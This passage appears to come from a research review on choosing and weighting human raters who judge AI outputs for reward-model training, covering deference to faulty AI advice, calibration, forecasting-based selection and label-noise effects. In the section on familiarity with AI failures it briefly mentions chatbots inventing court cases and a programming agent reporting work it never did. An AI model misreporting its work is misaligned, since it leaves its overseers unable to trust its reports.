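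Physicians offered unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered some faulty advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1%. If these averages cover all six cases and the errors only did harm in the three cases that contained them, the loss on those three was about twice as large, or nearly 30 percentage points for the first-choice diagnosis. Physicians could choose whether to use the chatbot, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read a faulty suggestion may have been larger.

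The trial had no group that worked without AI and none that received the same wrong advice from a senior colleague. It therefore shows that bad advice does harm, but not that it does more harm when it comes from an AI than from a person.

The timing of the AI's answer also seems to matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research at Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), reports that clinicians resisted faulty AI explanations better than lay people did. But clinicians too became more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Raters normally read an AI answer before forming their own. Asking them to answer first, as the video study did, might help, although it would make each rating slower and more expensive.

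Some professionals trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading. But a radiologist and an AI can both misread the same shadow on an X-ray, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings. A rater with these habits might reject sound AI answers and be overconfident when the AI agrees with them.

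These physicians and teachers were also using AI as an adviser while making their own decisions. Raters judge the AI's answer itself, and people hired to find faults may be more willing to object. The results are therefore a reason for concern about raters, but they don't directly measure how raters behave.

### Did experience protect anyone?

Experience protected radiologists considerably against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

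| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the AI's suggestions were right, but by almost 26 points when the suggestions were wrong. A developer who compared radiologists only on cases where the AI was right would conclude that experience hardly mattered and might hire the cheapest. But even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, and the moderately experienced ones did little better than the beginners.

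*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that junior trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with incorrect AI outputs. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

Experience made no significant difference among the Greek teachers. Even 20 years of teaching could add little, because teachers could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. The AI label had a larger effect on harsh grades among teachers with a master's degree or doctorate, those under 51 and those who felt confident with technology, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

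In another experiment, medical training seems to have given no protection. Physicians judged a treatment after an AI had classified patients by their sensitivity to it. Patients recovered at the same rate with and without the treatment, but the physicians failed to notice that it was useless, according to Digital Health Insights, a health technology news site. They did no better than lay people in an earlier study by the same researchers. Noticing the problem required comparing recovery rates, which is more a statistical skill than a clinical one.

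These results fit the research on when expertise helps. Radiologists practise reading mammograms, so an experienced one can form an independent judgement to compare with the AI's output. Counting correct answers and comparing recovery rates did not draw on the skills that the teachers and physicians had practised for years.

### How much of the advantage survives?

AI errors can be easy for the right person to catch when there is a clear standard to compare the output with, such as the programmers' tests or the rules of Lojban grammar. Without such a standard, experts probably keep much of their lead over less experienced people but catch far fewer errors than tests on human work might suggest. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists kept a large lead over the beginners but were still misled more than half the time. Research on human errors therefore seems more useful for predicting who will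 do best than how well they will do. A lawyer who finds 80% of the planted errors in contracts written by people is still a good choice for checking AI-written contracts, but a developer shouldn't use the 80% in a safety estimate.

It is still unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the AI. A matched test could use contracts containing mistakes by junior lawyers, by a model before training on human approval, and by the same model afterwards. Lawyers and lay raters would check these alongside sound contracts, each labelled at random as written by a human or an AI. Comparing judgements of the same contract under different labels would measure deference, and comparing hit rates for the two versions of the model would measure how much harder training had made its mistakes to spot. Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 70% would require roughly 290 judgements of faulty contracts per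 condition, and more if each lawyer judged several.

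## Which evaluator skills matter most?

Subject knowledge is the skill with the best evidence for helping people find errors. But research on forecasters suggests that people's past accuracy on similar items predicts their future accuracy better than any single skill or qualification.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked whether tests could separate good judges from bad ones, and whether skill at judging one subject carries over to others. They were mainly interested in debate, a training method in which two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides which model gave the most true, useful information. They suspected debate might work only with judges above some threshold of ability. A strong judge can follow an argument they would never have thought of, but a weak one may reward whatever appeals to their biases, which training would then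 amplify.

Irving and Askell also distinguished judging ability from knowledge. Expertise often doesn't carry over from one field to another, but they thought that skill at evaluating arguments might. If so, developers could look for "superjudges", as forecasting tournaments found superforecasters, amateurs who for years predicted world events better than many professionals.

Judges can also fail simply because they misunderstand the question. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science that Irving and Askell ran, this led the lay judge to side with the debater who was lying.

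### Subject knowledge

Some of the largest gaps between good and bad evaluators come from differences in subject knowledge. The mathematicians at Loughborough rejected every flawed proof, while the students rejected about half. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced radiologists did.

This knowledge has to be specific. Among medical residents with similar amounts of practice, those who knew more about the diseases in question were less prone to availability bias.

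*Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng, 2026) found almost no benefit from subject knowledge. In the experiment, 85 people played a homeowner using GPT-4o to find five ways to cut the household's energy bills. The study grouped them by how much they said they knew about energy use in buildings and by their AI literacy, the ability to use AI tools well and evaluate their output. The groups differed on only one of 20 measures, the rate at which they identified appliances, and AI literacy accounted for that difference (p = 0.037).

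Jung and colleagues suggest that language models may narrow the gap between experts and novices. But 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one positive result by chance, so the experiment is also weak evidence that AI literacy matters. Each group had only about 21 people, too few to detect a moderate difference. Participants also relied heavily on the model's analysis, so the experiment measured how people use a chatbot more than whether they catch its mistakes.

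Jung and colleagues review earlier studies that are closer to the rater's job and offer evidence that domain knowledge matters. In one, domain experts adjusted their trust in an AI system as they saw how well it performed, while novices kept relying on it too much regardless of its accuracy.

### The ability to do the task

Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Anyone can confirm that a finished sudoku is correct by reading its rows, columns and boxes, even if they could not have solved it. Similarly, the mathematicians in Weber's study did not research number theory, but they immediately rejected circular arguments.

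Other answers can't be checked with such a shortcut. To check a difficult diagnosis, a physician may have to work through the case again. The clinicians who checked GPT-4's answers to hard medical exam questions struggled to solve the questions themselves. One of them flagged a much smaller share of the flawed answers than a panel of clinicians did of flawed sentences about surgery. Because the materials and procedures differed, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from the clinicians' difficulty solving the questions.

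A developer could test whether solving ability predicts error detection by having candidates solve ten problems and then check finished answers to ten similar ones. If the candidates who solve more problems also catch more errors, solving ability is worth paying for. If not, the developer can hire from a larger and cheaper pool.

### General reasoning ability

People who are good at abstract reasoning are somewhat better at telling AI-written text from human text. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024) tested young American adults on 96 short texts in the style of online news posts. GPT-3.5 had written half of them, and participants judged whether each was written by a human or AI. After some of the texts, they saw two social media comments side by side and tried to pick the human one. They were right about 57% of the texts and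 78% of the comments.

Participants then took tests of several traits, including a reasoning test with nine puzzles that involved completing a visual pattern. Sensitivity (d′) to AI texts averaged 0.40 and was about 0.17 higher for each additional standard deviation on the reasoning test. That difference corresponds to roughly three percentage points of accuracy on single texts, and the equivalent gain on paired comments was about six points.

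Chein and colleagues call this relationship strong. It is very unlikely to be due to chance, but their figures imply that reasoning scores explained only about 9% of the variation in sensitivity between people. Hiring raters by these scores alone would turn away many good ones.

The other traits predicted accuracy even less well. Empathy had no detectable relationship with it. Scores on an attention test, in which people reported the direction of one arrow and ignored the arrows around it, predicted accuracy on the comments but not clearly on the texts. Heavy users of smartphones and social media were more likely to mistake AI texts for human ones.

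### Recognising AI text is not the same as finding errors

A person can be excellent at recognising AI text and poor at noticing when it is wrong. Someone who is good only at recognising AI text might flag a chatbot's flawless summary of a drug trial but miss the wrong dose in a student's summary, which a good error detector would catch. Raters usually know that a model wrote the answers they are judging, so recognising AI text doesn't directly help them.

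Judging the quality of a text is also a separate skill from identifying who wrote it. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) recruited 19 people who researched or worked with language models. Across texts in nine languages, these participants identified the human author 87.6% of the time on average, though their accuracy was close to chance on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Yet their preferences split evenly between human and AI text, and when they couldn't tell who had written something, they tended to prefer the AI's version.

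Some clues that help identify AI text could mislead someone rating its quality. Wang and colleagues found that human text included exact dates, named people and references more often than AI text, which was more generic. A rater who treats specific detail as a sign of quality might give extra credit to an invented citation.

Expertise also seems to affect people's ability to spot AI-written text differently from their ability to find errors in it. Chein and colleagues cite a study in which college faculty were no better than their students at spotting AI-written essays. That result doesn't show that faculty are no better than students at finding errors in those essays.

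The link between reasoning and AI detection is only indirect evidence about raters. Close reading and a willingness to test a first impression help with both detection and rating, so some carry-over is plausible. To measure it, researchers would need to give the same people a reasoning test and a set of AI answers with known errors.

### Familiarity with AI

People who edit AI text for a living can become very good at recognising it. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read articles of up to 1,000 words, half from American publications and half from AI models. One of the first five freelancers edited AI text every day and was almost always right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who did about as well. The table shows results for the first 60 articles, with sensitivity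 calculated from the published averages.

| | Frequent users of AI for writing (5) | Others (4) |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles recognised | 92.7% | 56.7% |
| Human articles mistaken for AI | 4.0% | 51.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 4.39 | 4.03 |

The other evaluators never used AI or used it only for tasks other than writing. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial".

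This skill can go out of date when the model changes. One of the five frequent users recognised between 87% and 100% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by a newer OpenAI model, o1-pro, and none when the researchers instructed o1-pro to write more like a human. This user had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. A second annotator, who looked mainly for typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude set, after flagging none in the first set.

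General AI use seems to help less than editing AI text. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) had 254 Czech speakers compare human and AI passages of about 100 words. How often the participants used AI did not predict their accuracy. Shorter passages offer fewer clues, which may partly explain why the freelancers' results differed. The freelancers' writing and editing experience may also have helped them as much as their use of AI did, and five people are too few to separate the two effects.

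Knowing how a language model works may not help people catch its mistakes. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested text with spelling or grammar mistakes. Half watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the others watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the system better but handed in letters with moderately more errors (0.67 standard deviations).

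Rismani and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and think the explanation may have made people trust the assistant too much. All the participants noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes, so the problem was mainly that they didn't correct them. The study was small, and watching a video doesn't make someone an expert in AI, but its result is a reason not to assume that a machine learning engineer will be a careful rater.

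Raters probably benefit most from knowing how a particular model fails. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent court cases has a reason to look up the next case it cites, and someone who has seen a programming agent report work it never did will run the code. The studies of AI detection don't test this knowledge.

### Calibration

Calibrated raters know which of their judgements to doubt, but without feedback people can be badly wrong about this. In Milička and colleagues' experiment, half the participants learned after each pair of passages whether they had chosen correctly. They were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who got no feedback until the end.

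The people without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain. At the top of the seven-point confidence scale, they were right less than half the time. Several were consistently wrong, probably because they kept applying a mistaken rule, such as assuming that AI text is always stiff and formal.

With feedback, high confidence was associated with high accuracy. Feedback seems to have helped people feel confident about the right pairs. It did not simply make them less confident, since average confidence was almost the same in the two groups, at 4.2 and 4.3.

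Among the freelancers, as among the medical residents described earlier, average confidence was a poor guide to skill. The frequent users of AI were right about 94% of the time and the others about 52%, but the two groups' average confidence differed by only 0.36 on a five-point scale.

Calibration is useful because a rater who recognises an item as too difficult can pass it on. Suppose a rater is right about 95% of the answers on familiar topics and 55% of the rest. If each kind makes up half the work, the rater's overall accuracy is 75%. If the rater can tell the two apart and sends the unfamiliar half to a specialist who is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 92.5%. A rater who can't tell them apart needs a second opinion on everything. (Developers can also use confidence to weight ratings.)

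Rating work seldom provides such feedback, but a developer could supply it by showing raters the answers to some test items.

### Checking claims against sources

Evaluators can catch some errors only by checking a source. An invented journal article can have a plausible title, a real author and a sensible date, so even a physician who knows the field well may not know whether it exists.

Many people say they check AI answers, but fewer describe comparing them with other sources. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. Only 25% mentioned comparing the answer with other sources, although some of the rest may have done so without saying so.

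Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that relying on suspicion could lead people to skip verification when errors are hard to spot. The risk grows once training on human feedback removes the errors that look suspicious.

Subject knowledge might even discourage checking. One respondent said they might not check an answer if they felt they knew the subject well enough. Skipping the check can save time when a person does know the subject, but people who feel knowledgeable also claim to recognise terms that researchers made up.

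The survey relied on people's own accounts of their habits, and many probably describe themselves as more careful than they are. It also didn't measure whether those who checked caught more errors. The closest evidence comes from the inexperienced reviewers who compared each medical trial's main outcome with the one registered in advance. They caught far more switched outcomes than the journals' usual reviewers, but their sensitivity was only slightly better. A rater needs to look up the source and understand it well enough to see whether the output matches it.

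A developer can observe this habit instead of asking raters about it. The developer can give a rater a test answer that cites a nonexistent study, then record whether the rater looks for the study before approving the answer.

### Care under repetitive work

Attention can lapse even in a short task. Milička and colleagues asked participants three easy questions about the topic of passages they had just read, and excluded the 33 of 291 people (11%) who got at least one wrong. The task had only 20 pairs of short passages, and a professional rater may read many more than that in a day.

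Carelessness can be much worse in paid crowd work. Russell and colleagues required a written explanation for every judgement, partly because crowd workers in an earlier study had evaluated long texts after spending only a few seconds on them. Professionals can be careless too. A translator in an earlier study failed to notice that some of the sentences were scrambled nonsense.

Working slowly is an unreliable sign of care. Response time did not predict accuracy in either group studied by Milička and colleagues, perhaps because extra time does little to help people who don't know what to look for. But in translation, the slower lay assessors found many more of the severe errors, perhaps partly because a bilingual reader can keep comparing a translation with its source.

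Most of these studies exclude inattentive people before analysis. That is sensible for research on what attentive people can do, but it means the results overstate how accurate raters are in ordinary work. The studies also don't show how much accuracy falls over a long shift. A developer could measure this by spreading answers with known errors through the day and comparing the share of errors raters catch in the first and last hours.

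### How forecasting tournaments find good judges

Forecasting offers the best-developed example of choosing judges by measured performance. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. Each forecast was a probability, which the researchers scored once the outcome was known.

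They used the Brier score, which for each question adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = Σ (forecast − outcome)²

An outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125 if it happens and 1.125 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

The same score would work for raters who estimate the probability that answer A is better than answer B, if the developer knows which answer is better. A rater who is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence scores 0.375 on average. An equally accurate rater who always claims to be certain scores 0.5, the same as someone who says 50% every time. The score therefore measures calibration as well as accuracy.

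Mellers and colleagues found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time. If success were mostly luck, people who did well on some questions would do no better than others on the next. This is encouraging for rater selection because forecasters, like raters, work without the prompt feedback that experts usually need, and good forecasters still stood out.

Several of the skills that might matter for raters also predicted accuracy in forecasting. The better forecasters had greater cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open-minded thinking, and they spent more time deliberating and updated their forecasts more often. Training in probability and working in teams also helped. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate education, so having a degree can't explain the differences.

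*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared psychological traits measured beforehand by self-report or tests, and found that intelligence consistently predicted forecasters' accuracy. But *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023), which reviews the evidence, concludes that past accuracy is a better predictor than knowledge or reasoning ability.

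A track record takes months to build, so researchers have looked for a faster way to identify good forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy on a wide variety of questions. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87, compared with about 0.30 between puzzle scores and the detection of AI text. The forecasting researchers designed their test specifically for forecasting, while Chein and colleagues used nine general puzzles, so the gap doesn't mean that reasoning matters less for detecting AI text.

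The test seems to work best for ruling people out. According to a commentary in the newsletter Telling the Future, it is particularly good at identifying the worst forecasters. The commentary also reports that the useful tasks measured specific abilities, such as extending a pattern, reasoning about probability and applying decision rules.

Irving and Askell ask whether skill carries over, and forecasting also provides some evidence that it does, because some superforecasters are accurate across many subjects. But forecasting questions all require the same kind of judgement, whereas a rater may have to check a proof and then a retirement plan. The physicians who overlooked a useless treatment show that people can be skilled at one judgement and poor at another within their own profession.

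### Credentials or test items?

Developers often choose raters by their qualifications and then interview them. They could instead give candidates a set of AI outputs whose errors are already known, and hire those who can tell the faulty outputs from the sound ones. This tests candidates on the job itself, so it can identify a skilled amateur or a professor who reads carelessly.

Irving and Askell point out, however, that developers most need human judgement on outputs whose right answer nobody knows, and they can't use those outputs to score candidates. They suggest starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judges don't. For example, a developer could have a few specialists agree on the errors in 100 legal answers, then use those answers to screen several hundred candidates. The candidates who score best may not do best on harder questions, so it would help to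 check whether the same people still score best as the questions get harder.

Short tests are better at excluding poor raters than at ranking good ones. Suppose candidates see 40 pairs of answers and must choose the better one in at least 26 to pass. Someone who guesses has about a 4% chance of passing, and someone who is right 75% of the time has about a 95% chance. But a mediocre rater who is right 65% of the time will pass more often than not. With 40 items, even the 75% rater's score could easily fall between about 60% and 90%, so the candidate who comes first may have been lucky.

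Candidates can also cheat on an online screening test by having a chatbot take it. Some contractors have already lost their jobs for using AI to do rating work. Test items that current chatbots get wrong would make cheating harder. A developer also needs to replace the items as models change, or it may hire people like the freelancer who recognised GPT-4o's articles but not o1-pro's.

Candidates will try harder on a test that decides whether they get a job than they do in routine work. Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, note that the strong incentives of tournaments reveal abilities that laboratory studies of typical performance miss. For raters, a hiring test may overstate typical performance, which is what the developer needs to be good. Hidden test items in normal work would measure typical performance.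 If one comparison in 20 has a known answer, a rater who makes 200 comparisons a week will complete 40 test items in four weeks without any extra work.

Credentials are still useful, because no set of 40 items can cover everything a profession knows. A pharmacist may notice a dangerous drug interaction that isn't on the test. Relevant experience can also be a good filter. Russell and colleagues recruited four more people who resembled their best annotator, and all four did well. But the researchers matched people by their actual work, which is more informative than a degree or job title.

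It therefore makes sense to hire evaluators based on their results on known items, then use hidden items to decide whom to keep. When a task needs specialist knowledge, developers can first use credentials to decide whom to test. They can skip this step for other tasks, such as checking whether an answer follows formatting instructions.

The evidence column in the table refers to finding errors in AI outputs, unless it says otherwise.

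| Skill | Where it matters most | Strength of evidence | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Answers that may apply the wrong principle or get a specialist fact wrong | Strong for errors of principle, weak for slips and omissions | Sound and faulty answers from the exact specialty |
| Ability to do the task | Answers that are hard to check without solving the problem again, such as difficult diagnoses | Weak, because it rests on comparisons between different materials | Solve some problems unaided, then check answers to similar ones |
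| General reasoning | Unfamiliar arguments and questions that cross several fields | Good for forecasting, modest for recognising AI text, indirect for finding errors | Arguments with planted gaps on subjects new to the rater |
| Calibration | Mixed batches in which some items are beyond the rater | Good evidence that people lack it without feedback, little on how much it improves ratings | Confidence reports on known items, scored with the Brier formula |
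| Checking sources | Citations, quotations, statistics and claims to have completed a task | Weak, because most of it is self-reported | A plausible but false citation, with a record of whether the rater looks it up |
| Familiarity with AI failures | Long, fluent answers and reports from AI agents | Strong but from few people for recognising AI text, largely untested for finding errors | Recent mistakes by the model that people will rate, replaced with each new version |
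| Care under repetitive work | Long documents and large batches | Good evidence that carelessness is common, little on how it grows over a shift | Hidden known items, with early and late hit rates compared |

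## How should feedback from raters of unequal skill be combined?

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that almost every deployed system combines ratings as if a single person had given them all, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three well-known RLHF projects. According to Coyne, when Anthropic collected ratings in 2022, it let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and banned a few very poor raters, but did not otherwise filter people by agreement. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

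Whether a crowd is wise depends on how its members go wrong. (The methods below also assume that everyone is trying to judge the same thing. If raters disagree over values, no weighting can show which of them is right.)

### A reliability term for each rater

The Bradley–Terry formula in the first section gives every rater the same chance of picking the better answer. A common extension adds a reliability term for each rater:

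P(rater prefers a to b) = σ(β_r(r_a − r_b))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of the two answers, β_r is the rater's reliability, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). β_r is unrelated to the penalty strength β in the first section. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses values from −1 to 1, where 1 describes a rater who follows the original formula, 0 one who guesses, and −1 one who systematically picks the worse answer. If one answer scores 2 points higher than the other, these raters pick it 88%, 50% and 12% of the time, respectively. The contractor who described choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst one would have a β_r near or below 0.

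*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses a different model, in which a rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with some probability and otherwise chooses at random. If the gap in quality is large enough, a rater with a β of 0.25 will get nearly every comparison right, but a rater who guesses half the time will be right at most 75% of the time. The β model is therefore better suited to raters with limited skill, and the guessing model to inattentive raters.

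Giving every rater the same β distorts the relative sizes of the gaps between answers. Suppose half the raters have a β of 1 and the other half guess. A minor error lowers an answer's score by 1 point and a dangerous one lowers it by 4. The pool picks the better answer 62% of the time when the error is minor and 74% when it is dangerous. Fitting a model with a β of 1 for everyone would give gaps of 0.47 and 1.05, so an error four times as bad would look only about twice as bad. Choosing another shared value doesn't help, because it scales both gaps by the same factor.

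How raters are assigned to topics also matters. If careful raters judged the medical answers and careless raters judged the legal ones, equally serious errors would produce a large gap in ratings between sound and flawed answers in medicine but a small one in law, and the reward model would learn to penalize legal errors very little.

The benefit of modelling raters separately depends on how bad the worst ones are. Shejole and colleagues tested several models on 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers said which of two faces was older. The model that treated all workers as equally reliable ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and the best model with a term for each worker ordered 79.2% correctly. On a smaller set of comparisons of reading difficulty, the figures were 68.0% and 70.0%. The makers of the face dataset had already removed workers who failed easy test items, which may explain the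 small gain on that dataset. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers until they made up 44% of the pool, the equal-reliability model got much worse, while the models with individual terms worsened far less.

### One expert against five lay raters

The simplest way to combine ratings is a majority vote. If five lay raters are each right 60% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. It would take 27 such raters to match one expert who is right 85% of the time.

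When the expert and the lay raters vote together, the best rule gives each person a weight equal to the log-odds of being right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

This rule works because each independent vote multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by p / (1 − p), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The expert's weight is 1.73 and each lay rater's is 0.41. Four unanimous lay raters add up to 1.62, so the expert should narrowly outvote them and would be right in about 53% of such cases. Five add up to 2.03 and should outvote the expert.

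Suppose some items involve a misconception that most lay people share, so each lay rater is right only 30% of the time on those items, while the expert is still right 85% of the time. The table compares the two kinds of item, splitting tied votes evenly.

| Who decides | Ordinary items | Items with a shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| One lay rater | 60% | 30% |
| Majority of five lay raters | 68% | 16% |
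| Expert and five lay raters, equal votes | 75% | 28% |
| Expert and five lay raters, weighted for ordinary items | 85% | 71% |
| Expert alone | 85% | 85% |

On the misconception items, adding lay raters makes the result worse. A majority of 25 would be right less than 2% of the time.

Even on the ordinary items, the five lay raters add almost nothing to the expert's accuracy. The weighted vote overrules the expert only when all five disagree, which raises accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. Counting all six votes equally lowers it by almost ten points. A developer who has already paid for an expert's rating should therefore not average it with a handful of lay ratings, and would do better to spend the money on expert ratings of more items.

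### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Setting these weights requires knowing how accurate each rater is, but developers often have no answer key. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that needs only the ratings. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, describe it as estimating a table of error rates for each rater, so it can distinguish someone who misses faulty answers from someone who rejects sound ones. The method starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority's. It scores every rater against those answers, uses the scores to weight the votes and work out new answers, and repeats these steps until the results settle.

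A small case shows why agreement can reveal accuracy. For yes-or-no questions, if two raters are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are independent, the rate A at which they agree satisfies

2A − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Raters' accuracy can be estimated from how often they agree, without an answer key. Suppose Ana agrees with Ben on 66% of items and with Cleo on 58%, while Ben and Cleo agree on 54%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the two values that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64, where p is the share of items she gets right, so she is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 70% for Ben and 60% for Cleo.

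But 0.64 also has a negative square root, so the same agreement rates would arise if Ana were right 10% of the time, Ben 30% and Cleo 40%. We can't distinguish the two cases from the ratings alone, so the method has to assume that raters are mostly right. It also assumes that their mistakes are independent once the true answer is known, and that each rater is equally accurate on every item with the same true answer.

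The same ambiguity arises when a system learns rewards and reliability together. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gave each simulated rater a trust value that training could raise, shrink to zero or make negative. A negative value reversed that rater's choices. All raters count equally early in training, so the system learns a reward that fits the larger group's choices, then gives more weight to raters who agree with it. The learned reward had the right direction in about 99% of simulated settings where reliable raters were in the majority, but without that majority the system can learn the opposite of the intended reward.

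Ghiasvand and colleagues compared ways to train a text classifier on real crowd labels. The table shows the accuracy of their mid-sized model when several people had labelled each text. "Joint learning", their own method, estimates each person's reliability while training the model.

| Task | All labels, no weighting | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Joint learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
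| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

Majority voting was sometimes worse than doing nothing, because unreliable workers could outvote reliable ones. For the first three tasks, the researchers built the pool from the most and least accurate workers, which makes reliability estimates look more useful than they would be in an ordinary pool. On the Reddit task, where trained raters of similar quality labelled the data, no method had a meaningful advantage.

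Dawid and Skene's method doesn't work when each comparison has only one rating, because there is no agreement to measure. Joint learning does, because the model's predictions provide a common standard for comparing raters who never saw the same item. It gives more weight to raters whose labels fit the pattern the model is learning, and less to those whose labels look random. With a single label per comment, this raised accuracy on the personal-attack task from 84.7% to 92.4%. The models were small classifiers, so it is unclear how large the gain would be for a modern reward model.

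### How a shared mistake fools the estimate

Raters who share a misconception make mistakes on the same items, which violates the method's assumption that mistakes are independent. The method then treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy, even though it comes from the misconception.

In the voting example, suppose a third of the items involve the shared misconception. The lay raters are then right on 50% of items, agree with one another on 54%, and agree with the expert on 50%. Under the formula above, these rates imply that each lay rater is 64% accurate and that the expert is guessing. If every item involved the misconception, the lay raters would appear to be right 70% of the time and the expert 15%, and a system that can reverse raters' judgments would reverse the expert's.

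This could plausibly happen in practice. In the large translation study described earlier, crowd workers, unlike professionals, seemed to prefer literal translations. In a pool with many crowd workers and a few professionals, estimating rater skill from agreement might well have given the professionals lower scores.

A few items with known answers can prevent this, provided they include items that lay people tend to get wrong. On 30 misconception items, the expert would get about 25 right and each lay rater about nine. If the known items were all easy, the gap would be much smaller.

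### What label errors do to the trained model

Random errors mostly make training less efficient. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, the signal is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so detecting a slight preference takes roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. That is four times as many if a quarter of the labels are wrong, and 25 times as many if 40% are. The preference still points the right way as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

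Experiments support this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B after replacing some or all of the labels at random. With a quarter of the labels corrupted, the model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, close to its score with clean labels. With every label random, it scored 0.532, about the same as guessing. Performance fell less on safety questions than on reasoning and difficult chat questions. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also found in simulations that noisier comparisons produced worse reward models.

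The choice of training objective can also limit the damage from wrong labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies objectives in which a prediction's penalties under the two opposite labels always add up to the same constant. Randomly flipped labels then shrink the differences in penalty between good and bad models but don't change which model has the lowest penalty. This guarantee fails if the flips are not random.

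When most labels for a type of question are wrong, training teaches the wrong answer. In one of Ghiasvand and colleagues' simulations, three raters labelled two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. One was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, so about 63% of the labels were wrong. Guessing would score 50%, but after training on these labels the smallest model scored 51%, the middle one 46% and the largest 26%. The largest model had learned the raters' mistakes most thoroughly, though it scored 78% when trained on correct labels.

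Joint learning brought the largest model back up to 76%, even though two of the three raters were usually wrong. The model probably favored the accurate rater because it had already learned something about the physical world before this training. That earlier learning would not help on a question where the model started out with the same error as the raters.

Some systematic errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also shifted ratings systematically, as a uniformly strict or generous rater might, and the reward models barely changed, because such a shift does not alter the order of the answers. Systematic errors are dangerous when they favour one kind of answer over another, like the preference for a confident wrong dose described in the first section.

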